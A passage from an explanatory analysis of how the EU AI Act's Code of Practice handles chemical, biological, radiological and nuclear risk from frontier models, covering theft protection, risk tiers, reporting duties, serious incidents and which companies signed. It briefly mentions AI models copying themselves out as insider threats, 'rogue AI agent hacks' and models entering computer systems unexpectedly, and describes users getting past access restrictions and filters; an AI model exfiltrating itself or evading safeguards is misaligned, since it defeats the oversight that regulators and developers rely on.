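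But if everyone who gets past the filters can also get past the refusals, the refusals add nothing and the figure stays at 0.32. Even on the more favourable assumption, almost no room remains for a safeguard to weaken over time. Alder would have a stronger case if it also limited the model's biological abilities to vetted users.

### Protecting the model from theft

Filters and vetting protect only the copies of a model that the company controls. Under Commitment 6, signatories must also secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, from development until they securely delete the parameters or publish them for download.

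Each company first defines a Security Goal, which names the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state attackers from outside. The glossary describes the outside attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation, and who already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. Insiders include staff and AI models that might copy themselves out, and the definition also covers accidental leaks.

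Companies must include any "other expected threat actors", but the chapter does not name hostile states, which are among the best-equipped thieves. Companies therefore have some discretion over whether to include them. A state would probably have more use for a model in METR's second tier, which could improve an existing weapons programme, than for one that mainly helps beginners.

Appendix 4 lists the measures that companies must take to meet the goal:

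| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| General security | Strong login controls, protection against phishing, regular software updates |
| Stored parameters | A register of every copy, encryption, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
| Software and people with access | Access only for those who need it, with a review at least every six months; limits on how much data can leave |
| Insiders | Background checks, training, isolation of models from other systems |
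| Checking that it works | Simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, a team that responds to alerts |

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. METR's sample would require strong security early for the first tier, since a thief could take the model before its release. By November 2025 the sample called for independent assurance, before development began, that the company met level SL3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. METR describes this level as protection against well-resourced, motivated non-state attackers, who are similar to the Code's reference attacker.

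None of the security commitment applies to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption suits CBRN poorly because the chapter compares capabilities in general. A model could be worse than an open one at most things and still be better at virology, particularly if the open model's developer had filtered its training data. If signatories read the exemption in light of the chapter's purpose, as they are asked to in recital (i), they should claim it only if the open model is also at least as capable in the fields relevant to CBRN.

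The exemption will cover more models as open ones improve. It removes only the security duty, so a company that uses it must still decide whether its model's CBRN risk is acceptable and apply suitable safety mitigations.

### Should companies set their own limits?

The main objection to Commitment 4 is that companies choose how much risk to impose on other people. A company earns money from a release, while most of the people an attack might harm have no say in the decision. In July 2025, CSET wrote that AI companies' thresholds for acceptable risk appeared to be "almost universally undefined" and that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution. The Code requires signatories to define a threshold, but a company can still choose a lenient one. CSET also criticised the limited publication of Frameworks and Model Reports, which makes it hard for outsiders to notice a lenient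 threshold.

CSET saw some protection in requiring companies to set their tiers in advance, because they then cannot adjust their tolerance when a release is due. This is only partly true, because a company must have approved its Framework at least two weeks before it releases a model but may update the Framework later as appropriate. Each update must include a changelog with reasons, and the company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the update. A company could therefore still loosen a tier shortly before a release, but it would have to explain the change to the regulator.

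The usual defence of self-set tiers is that the science can't yet support a common threshold. To set one test score for every company, the AI Office would have to know how scores relate to actual harm, and METR warns that there is no clear mapping between them. The two studies of novices described earlier show how much results can depend on the kind of test. A fixed score could also become outdated quickly, and companies might train their models to stay just below it.

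This is a good argument against a common test score, but a weaker one against a common limit on risk. Alder's limit of 0.1 percentage points a year reflects a judgement about how much danger the public should bear, not a finding from biology, and elected governments are better placed to make that judgement than a company with a product to sell. METR's notes on overall risk cite one proposal of this kind, which uses the example of a 10% annual limit on the chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A similar limit for CBRN would at least make the tolerated risk explicit. People could still disagree about whether a company met it, because a few generous assumptions could bring almost any estimate below the limit.

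Supporters of the present approach can also point to the AI Office's power to review a company's reasons. Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Office does not have to accept a tier just because a company has justified it in writing. The Office can also compare companies' tiers. The glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers of these models accept. A company whose CBRN tier begins much later than its competitors' tiers would struggle to call its Framework state-of-the-art. The comparison is less useful if all the companies become more lenient together.

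The AI Office could go further without setting a fixed threshold by adopting a presumption like METR's in guidance. Signatories must follow such guidance when they interpret the chapter. Any model that matched certain reference models on biology tests would be presumed to have reached the first tier unless its provider showed otherwise. Companies could still use better evidence and set their own higher tiers. Birch could argue that its laboratory study mattered more than its written scores, but it would have to persuade the AI Office instead of relying on its own choice of test.

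## What signatories must report to the AI Office

Signatories must give the AI Office access to their Framework, which covers all their models, and to a Model Report on each model, so that the Office can question their CBRN tiers and test results. They must also report serious incidents and keep more detailed records in case the Office asks for them.

### Documents and deadlines

The European Commission's chapter sets these deadlines:

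| Document | Deadline | Permitted redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, and each update | Five business days after the company confirms it | None |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market | Those that national security law requires |
| Updated Model Report | Five business days after the company confirms it; at least every six months for its most capable models | Those that national security law requires |
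| First report on a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Those that other EU law requires |

A company confirms a document by passing it through its own approval procedure. It must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model and at least two weeks before releasing that model. The AI Office should have the Framework about a week before release.

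A company can submit its Model Report on the day it releases a model, so the Office may be unable to study the CBRN evidence before customers start using the model. The company can also postpone the full report by up to 15 business days if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company must then send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. For up to three weeks, the Office could have the company's argument about biological weapons without most of the test results that support it. If the model is free to download, people may make many copies in that time.

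A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model is unchanged, is about to be replaced, or counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. A material increase in biological risk alone would rule out the last exception.

At least once a year, a company must also assess whether its Framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it, listing any departures and the reasons for them. The third draft had dropped the check on adherence, but the final text restored it. The duty to notify the AI Office covers the Framework and its updates but not this assessment, so the Office might have to ask to find out that a company had skipped a chemistry test it had promised in its Framework.

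### What a Model Report must contain on CBRN

The company must justify in detail in its Model Report why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead. Larkspur's fictional developer might write that its justification would no longer hold if novices turned out to succeed twice as often in the laboratory, or if someone found a reliable way past its filters. Either would give the developer grounds to update the report.

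The evidence has to include:

- The risk modelling and estimates, with a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the fully elicited model.
- All evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any comparison with human performance.
- At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcript that materially affected the company's view of the risk.
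- The safeguards, including their limitations, and the security measures.
- Available reports from independent external evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification if no external evaluator tested the model.
- Plans for developing the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ.

Comparing the levels of risk with and without safeguards is especially useful for CBRN. If only the safeguards keep the risk low, theft of the model or a successful jailbreak matters much more.

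Five samples are enough to reveal a common fault, such as a grader marking refusals as wrong answers, but will usually miss a rare one. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of cases, the chance that five random samples include at least one is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. The Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. It can ask for more than five, and the company must then provide a sufficiently large number.

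The company gives the Office external evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so an earlier agreement with a biosecurity group could keep part of that group's report from the Office. The evaluators keep control over publication.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that companies still have "considerable discretion" over how they document biological risk and communicate it to the Office. Their methods, baselines and formats differ, so the results are hard to compare. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and wants companies to evaluate trusted access programmes, which give approved users abilities that other customers can't get. GovAI has an interest here because it belongs to the consortium that the AI Office hired to work on CBRN risk, as fellow member SecureBio (2026)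 announced. But its complaint is consistent with the Code's text, which lets each company choose the form of its risk estimates.

Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly, in the opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, that nobody compels providers to disclose certain choices as decisions, such as what "safe" means or when to stop testing. This is too strong for signatories, who must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed and, under Measure 10.1, keep track of their key decisions and justify their choice of methods. But the Office sees the Measure 10.1 records only if it requests them, and no measure expressly requires a company to explain why it stopped testing. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

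### Redactions under national security law

A signatory may redact a Model Report only if a national security law that applies to the signatory requires the redaction. Commercial secrecy and a general fear of leaks aren't sufficient reasons. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what companies submit, and the AI Office can specify a secure channel for sending it.

The exception is likely to matter most for nuclear risk. If a company has tested its model with a government's help, the questions, the answer key and the model's answers may be classified. The company could then break its home country's law by giving a foreign regulator five sample transcripts. The AI Office would receive the conclusion that nuclear risk is acceptable, with little of the evidence for it. A proxy test on unclassified problems avoids only some of this problem.

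Much less biological information is classified. A set of questions about dangerous viruses can be too sensitive to publish but still lawful to share with a regulator, so a signatory would normally have to provide it. The exception would cover biological test material if, for example, a government agency had supplied it under secrecy rules. The chapter has no procedure for checking a signatory's claim that the exception applies, but the Office could at least ask which law requires each redaction.

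The Code has no national security exception for frameworks, so a company that bases a nuclear risk tier on classified information would have to describe the tier in unclassified terms.

### What companies may leave out in public

Under Measure 10.2, a company must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A published summary of a Model Report must describe, in general terms, the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

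Developers have good security reasons to withhold the biology questions in a test or the details of a filter. The commercial exception is harder to justify for CBRN. The finding that novices succeed one and a half times as often with Larkspur would be of little use to an attacker, but its developer might prefer that competitors and customers did not see it. Outsiders usually can't tell whether an omission is for security or commercial reasons.

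Companies provide more detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards only to the AI Office, on request. They must keep these descriptions for at least ten years after the model's release.

### Who answers for the risk inside the company

Commitment 8 requires signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk and to give those people enough staff, money, computing power and information. A company is presumed to have met the first requirement if it divides the work in this way, as appropriate for its risks:

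- **Oversight:** a committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run activities such as research and product development. They manage the risk and the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities.
- **Assurance:** a head of internal audit or similar, who reports to the board on whether the process is adequate.

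The head of research must therefore answer for a model's CBRN risk, while an executive who is not responsible for the model's release must support and monitor risk management, including by conducting risk assessments. Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement, such as giving oversight to one board member.

On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of these duties. It interprets the Code by its ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose, and compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It focuses on the four roles because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and provides a detailed checklist for them. Companies must also describe the division of responsibilities in their Frameworks, so the AI Office can check who holds each role.

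The commitment does not require anyone in these roles to know about weapons. But for CBRN risks, the duty to provide "access to information and knowledge" should at least mean that the responsible executives can consult biologists, chemists and nuclear specialists.

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples of what indicates one include staff who are comfortable raising concerns, a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. The third draft contained a commitment not to retaliate, but the final text lists this only as an example, which makes it harder to argue that a single retaliatory dismissal breaks the Code. A biologist who thinks managers ignored a worrying test result would have firmer protection under the EU's whistleblower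 directive, where it applies.

### Serious incidents

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

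The Code adapts this to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the events signatories must report. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report | CBRN example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days | Radioactive contamination permanently closes a waterworks |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | Within 5 days | A thief copies a model with dangerous biological abilities |
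| Death | Within 10 days | A victim of a chemical attack dies |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Within 15 days | A poisoning victim survives with serious injuries |

The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution. National authorities also receive the reports where applicable.

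The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. That could be months after a biological attack, when investigators find the attacker's chat history. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model contributed. Companies must report "without undue delay", so the deadlines are best read as outer limits. This matters if a disease is spreading, because ten days would be a long time to wait.

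In the first report, the company describes the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and its own response. It can add the root cause later, including the prompts used and any failure of its safeguards. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies must keep their incident records for at least five years, up from 36 months in the third draft.

The Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss, when a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses appear in incident reports only if they form a pattern connected to a serious incident. Otherwise, they are mainly a reason for a company to reconsider its own assessment.

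### Anthropic's five cases of possible biological misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. In each case, the users had bypassed Anthropic's regional access restrictions.

| Subject of the research | Claude's part in it |
|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more harmful | Filters blocked help with a grant application; Claude later helped edit research documents |
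| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weaker models helped with planning and data analysis for several weeks |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Molecules from animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding medicines | Claude helped build a collection and a tool for designing variants |
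| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Claude helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports |

Anthropic banned accounts in all these cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the chikungunya case, it also shared its findings with other AI companies and with government authorities, which it does not name. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it reports no resulting injury. It judged that Claude's help with the bird flu research was limited and mostly clerical.

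Speaking in Dublin at around the same time, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called for global AI rules and described "cyber risks and bio risks" as very serious. The news site Axadle Times presented her remarks as following Anthropic's report. Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*, a Romanian article based on Politico's reporting, linked the same appearance to a former Anthropic engineer's warning about human extinction. On another occasion, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that current risks were mainly in cybersecurity and described biological weapons as a possible future danger. None of these articles quotes her on how the Code applies to the five cases, so the classification below is an analysis of the Code's text,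 not an official finding.

On the published facts, none of the five is a serious incident, because Anthropic reports none of the harms in the Act's definition. Helping a scientist plan dangerous research creates a risk, but the definition requires actual harm. The unauthorised access was not obviously a serious cybersecurity breach either, since Anthropic does not report that these users stole its models or broke into its systems.

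Whether any of them is a near miss depends on how broadly one reads "could have happened". If every blocked request about a dangerous virus counted, companies would have more near misses than they could usefully study. A more workable reading would require that a plausible path to harm had already begun. The bird flu case comes closest to this, because Anthropic thought the research group probably had physical access to the virus, and the CBRN entry covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks. But the research plan was at a very early stage, and Claude added little.

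The chikungunya case is harder to classify because the filters stopped the original requests, but the research continued and Claude later helped with documents about it. The orthopoxvirus application focused on weakening a virus, and the venom and toxin projects had largely therapeutic aims. Without evidence that harm was close, these last three are probably neither serious incidents nor near misses.

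Even so, Anthropic cannot ignore these cases, because its duty as a signatory to monitor models after release covers what it learned from them. If the cases materially undermine its reasons for considering a model's CBRN risk acceptable, it must also update that model's report, whether or not they count as near misses.

The report on Opus 5 is the clearest candidate for an update. Anthropic's filters were meant mainly to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and it says they largely allowed the venom and toxin work by design. But the people in these cases were trained scientists, and a model might help them cause greater harm. Anthropic concludes that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users. The report would need a new justification if it relied on filters and regional restrictions to contain this risk, but it might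 need little change if it already allowed for skilled users who evade those restrictions. The Act's own deadline for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models in the bird flu case, is August 2027 because the model came out before August 2025.

The AI Office could therefore learn of such cases only through an updated Model Report, possibly months later, unless the company chose to tell it sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic have done so with hacking incidents, telling the Commission before making them public, according to Commission officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. GovAI recommends that providers set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting specifically for biological risk, which would make early warnings less dependent on a company's goodwill. For the five cases, the Office can also ask Anthropic for its records, or use its formal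 powers to request information.

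## Who signed, who signed in part and who declined, July 2025 to December 2026

The CBRN commitments bind only companies that have signed the Safety and Security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other large developers signed the whole Code in time for the Commission's first list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list.

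### The lists of signatories

On 17 July 2025, a week after the Code was published, the AI Office invited providers to sign it. In the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Office offered signatories streamlined compliance and promised to list their names on 1 August, the day before the Act's duties began to apply. A senior executive, or someone else who could bind the company, had to sign the form. Companies could sign later, but the Commission asked those with models already on the market to sign before 1 August.

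The first list of signatories had 26 companies, as Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The table shows how the list changed. It leaves out xAI, which the Commission has always listed separately.

| List | Companies | Joined since the previous list | Left since the previous list |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 4 August 2025 | 26 | – | – |
| European Commission, 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | Re-AuditIA |
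| European Commission, 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| European Commission, 9 September 2026 | 21 | None | None |

Eighteen of the original 26 companies were still on the list in September 2026, the latest date for which its contents can be confirmed.

The Commission does not explain the departures. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and some small companies may have done so before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission may also have removed companies that were not eligible, since only a company that provides a general-purpose model, or might provide one in future, can sign. The departures made little difference to CBRN risk because no developer of a leading model was among them.

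Google signed the Code, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned in a blog post that the Act and the Code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI" (quoted in Kroet).

### Which signatures matter for CBRN

The safety chapter has practical effect only for a company with a systemic-risk model. Other companies can sign it, but the European Commission (2025) expects them to specify which of their models they will apply it to. The published list names 21 companies but does not show which of the smaller signatories chose to do this, so it is not evidence that all 21 test their models for CBRN risk.

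Training compute is the best public basis for separating the two groups, though companies often keep it secret. Some of these placings are therefore judgements:

| Does the safety chapter have effect now? | Companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | CSET counted at least one model from each above 10^25 FLOP |
| Probably | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI | They develop large general-purpose models of their own, but the compute is less well documented |
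| Probably not | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | Mostly smaller or more specialised models, with no clear sign of training above the threshold |

In the statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter also gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 as examples of models to which these duties apply. Cohere and IBM are the least certain entries in the last row, because both train large language models for businesses.

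The Commission's count suggests that the first two groups are about the right size. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in October 2026 that the Commission had sent safety questions to roughly ten companies with the most advanced models. If the Commission approached every provider of a systemic-risk model, no more than about ten of the 22 companies on its list provide one, and fewer if some of the ten never signed.

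A company can move from the last group to the first by training a larger model. If it has already signed the safety chapter, the CBRN commitments apply to that model without a new decision. If it has not, it must sign or comply with Article 55 another way.

### xAI's partial signature

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter. As Shah reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI code of practice*, the company wrote on X that it supported AI safety. It called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach.

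xAI has therefore made the same commitments on CBRN as OpenAI and Anthropic. It has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright obligations.

xAI's choice is some evidence that the industry's main quarrel with the Code was not about weapons. A company with no reluctance to attack EU rules could have rejected the safety chapter as well, and it didn't. But accepting the chapter may also have cost xAI little, since Article 55 would have required it to assess systemic risk anyway.

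It is less clear who holds the commitment now. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. The EU list still named xAI in September. When the White House met the companies behind a voluntary US accord on AI in December, the list of participants included SpaceX but not xAI, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Whether xAI's signature still applies depends on which company is now the provider under the Act. If it is still xAI, as a subsidiary of SpaceX, xAI remains the signatory. If SpaceX is now the provider, Article 55 applies to SpaceX by law, but xAI's voluntary signature does not necessarily pass to it. A new form signed by SpaceX would remove the doubt.

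### Meta's refusal

Meta declined to sign in July 2025. According to Shah, it said the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained measures that went far beyond the scope of the Act. Kroet quotes Meta as saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI".

The complaint about scope has some merit. Article 55 requires model evaluations and risk assessment, but it does not mention CBRN tiers, safety margins or independent external evaluators with 20 business days for their work. The Commission says that the Code only describes one way to meet the existing duties and that companies can choose another.

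The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, at least for CBRN, because a company that doesn't sign the Code has to satisfy Article 55 without an agreed description of what is enough. In the gap analysis that the Commission suggests, Meta would also have to compare its measures with the same CBRN provisions it declined to sign.

Meta would struggle to argue that Article 55 does not apply to it, because it reported training Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold for systemic risk. That model came out in 2024, so Meta has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, but the later deadline does not cover Meta's newer models.

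Meta has its own published policy, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear weapons. Under that version, Meta would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, and would not release one that brought a person significantly closer to carrying out such a scenario. These thresholds resemble the Code's tiers. The "uniquely" condition is hard to meet, however, because a new model may not count as unique if other models already offer the same dangerous help, however much it helps an attacker.

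Meta had still not signed the Code at the end of July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By then it was less opposed to voluntary commitments elsewhere. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the US accord at a state dinner and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the EU Code, attended the event for the accord but did not sign it.

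CNA reports that the companies in the accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Both ideas have counterparts in the Code, so Meta does not seem to object to outside checks in principle. But the controls the White House described in December were mainly about models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways. CNA's account of the meeting does not mention CBRN.

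Meta also did not sign the Paris call, an international declaration on AI safety that Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere signed in November 2026. Those companies promised to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google had not signed the declaration either, although it had signed the Code.

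### Chinese developers

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are missing from all four versions of the Commission's list. The Act still binds them if they offer their models in the EU.

Whether they owe the additional duties of Article 55 depends on the model. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common approximation for training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold for systemic risk.

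V3 therefore fell outside the Act's presumption of systemic risk, although the Commission could have designated it as a systemic-risk model. DeepSeek and its competitors have since trained other models, each of which needs its own calculation.

When the Code came out, none of the three had published a policy with CBRN thresholds like Meta's. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework in July 2025 that covers biological and chemical misuse, but it does not bind these companies. The Act does not require a provider to publish its weapons tests. But if a provider has no Framework or Model Report under the Code, the AI Office has to ask for evidence that a signatory would send routinely.

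This matters beyond the three companies because Alibaba and DeepSeek release many of their models for anyone to download. A careless release by a company that has not signed the Code could weaken the case for precautions by signatories, because the Code's security exemption and arguments about how much risk a new model adds both depend on what people can already download.

Virkkunen said in an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had sent several Chinese developers binding requests for information. She did not name the developers, and the reports do not make clear whether the requests concerned safety, copyright or both.

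### What signing changes

Because Article 55 applies either way, signing mainly changes how a company shows the AI Office that it complies.

| | Signatory to the safety chapter | Provider that has not signed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point on CBRN | Must treat the risk as identified | Must explain how it identified the risk, or why it excluded it |
| Deciding whether the risk is acceptable | Must use systemic risk tiers | May use another method if it is adequate |
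| What the AI Office mainly checks | Whether the company keeps to the Code | Whether the company's own measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and model access | Fewer expected | More expected, throughout the model's life |

The Commission expects to ask non-signatories for more information because it knows less about how they comply. It may also ask about later modifications to a model.

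The Commission also acknowledged that signatories might need time, for example to install the cybersecurity measures that protect a model from theft. It wrote that it would "not necessarily" treat an early shortfall as a broken commitment and would presume good faith. The law firm Bristows leaves out "necessarily", which makes the assurance firmer. In the first year, the AI Office offered to work closely with signatories so that they could release models without delay.

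A signature covers only the text the company signed. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version. If a future version specifies a baseline for CBRN uplift or a common limit on risk, companies will be free to decline to sign it.

### Does refusing cost anything?

A company could reasonably conclude that it loses little by refusing to sign. It has the same legal duties either way, and signing would not prove compliance. Without signing, it can still choose measures that suit its business, including whichever of the code's CBRN measures it likes.

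According to the Commission, a company is free not to sign but will later have to explain and defend its choices to the AI Office. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation is hard to reconcile with Meta's refusal, which did not by itself keep any of its models off the market.

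In the first large round of requests, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies. It confirmed this on 1 September 2026 but named none of them, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported. The Commission's list of signatories then had 22 companies, including xAI, so at least nine of the recipients had not signed. But Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had also received requests, even though both had signed.

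The requests do not show whether non-signatories had to answer more or harder questions than signatories, as the Commission had led them to expect, so the extra burden of refusing to sign is still mostly a prediction. That burden also depends on how much staff time the AI Office has. Its safety team had 38 people in July 2026, according to Soares, and assessing an unfamiliar method for measuring biological risk takes them longer than checking a report against the Code.

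A company as large as Meta can afford the paperwork. Its bigger problem is the risk of choosing a method that the AI Office later rejects, perhaps after customers are already using the model. A smaller developer with no CBRN specialists would probably find the Code more useful, because without the Code it would have to invent a method and persuade a regulator that the method works.

### The Signatory Taskforce

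Signing also lets a company take part in discussions about how to apply the Code. The AI Office announced the Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026). The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported 29 signatories that week.

The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce. Membership is optional, but most signatories joined, as Werner (2026) reported in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Members exchange views on applying the commitments and discuss new research, and they may comment on draft guidance and hear from outside parties. The rules require only one meeting a year, but the Taskforce held its fourth in July 2026, less than six months after the announcement.

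The Taskforce gives member companies an early view of how the regulator interprets vague provisions and a chance to influence that interpretation. It cannot change the Code, and its comments do not replace public consultation. Meta and biosecurity researchers can respond to public consultations but are not members, even though the researchers may know more than most members about what makes a CBRN test informative. The AI Office publishes the member list and short meeting summaries, leaving out confidential business information.

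The July meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which directly affect CBRN. These clauses, found in some companies' Frameworks, allow a company to go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. CADE reports that the AI Office told members such clauses were only for exceptional circumstances and needed appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) adds that the Office set strict conditions on evidence and procedure in a report it published on 3 August.

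If a competitor outside the Code releases a downloadable model that gives novices good advice on growing viruses, a signatory might argue that holding back its own model would protect nobody, since an attacker can use the competitor's. The signatory would first have to show that the competitor's model is as helpful to an attacker, which takes the same difficult testing as assessing its own. Even then, a second model could reach more people or make up for errors in the first. The clause also fits poorly with Measure 4.2, under which a signatory may proceed only if it judges the risk from its own model acceptable.

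## What signatories have done about CBRN risk since August 2025

The largest signatories test their models for weapons risk and publish some of the results, with OpenAI and Anthropic publishing the most. Before the Act's duties began in August 2025, each had released a model with extra safeguards because it might help a novice make a biological weapon. They still judge new models mainly under their own policies, so it is hard to tell how much of this work the Code has caused.

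### The companies' tiers

The Code requires each company to have at least one measurable CBRN tier that its models have not reached. The table compares six signatories' published positions. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic are from September 2026 and the others are from 2025. A dash marks a point that depends on the individual model.

| Company | Fields covered | Tiers | Highest tier reached | External evaluators | Safeguards |
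|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology, chemistry | High: meaningful help for novices with known severe threats. Critical: help for experts with a new and highly dangerous threat, or doing the whole job without people | High (GPT-6 Astra) | SecureBio | Trained refusals, filters, stricter refusals for users flagged as high-risk |
| Anthropic | Biology, chemistry | CB-1: significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. CB-2: help with new weapons that could replace scarce experts | CB-1 (Claude Opus 5.5) | METR, Frontier Design | Filters, with a vetting programme for life scientists |
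| Google | All four | One level: help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | None (Gemini 3 Pro) | UK AI Security Institute and others | A reviewed safety case before release, once a model reaches the level |
| xAI | All four, with a release limit for biology and chemistry | The system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | – | – | Trained refusals and filters |
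| Amazon | All four | One threshold: expert-level teaching that lets a non-expert reliably make and use a weapon | None (Nova Premier) | – | No release above the threshold without suitable safeguards |
| Microsoft | All four | Four levels, from low to critical | – | – | Extra safeguards before release at the top two levels |

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a CBRN tier that their models have reached and a higher one that they have not. Google and Amazon each had only one tier, which is enough until one of their models reaches it.

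xAI's limit is easy to measure, but it measures refusals and filters rather than the model's abilities. A new Grok model could be much better at virology than the last one and still pass, as long as it declined enough of the restricted requests. The Code's tiers have to describe capability, so xAI would need something more in the Framework it gives the AI Office. That document can differ from the policy on its website.

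It is harder to tell what Mistral has done. METR's December 2025 comparison of published safety policies covered twelve companies, but not Mistral. Mistral may still have a Framework, because signatories do not always have to publish one.

### What the companies were already doing

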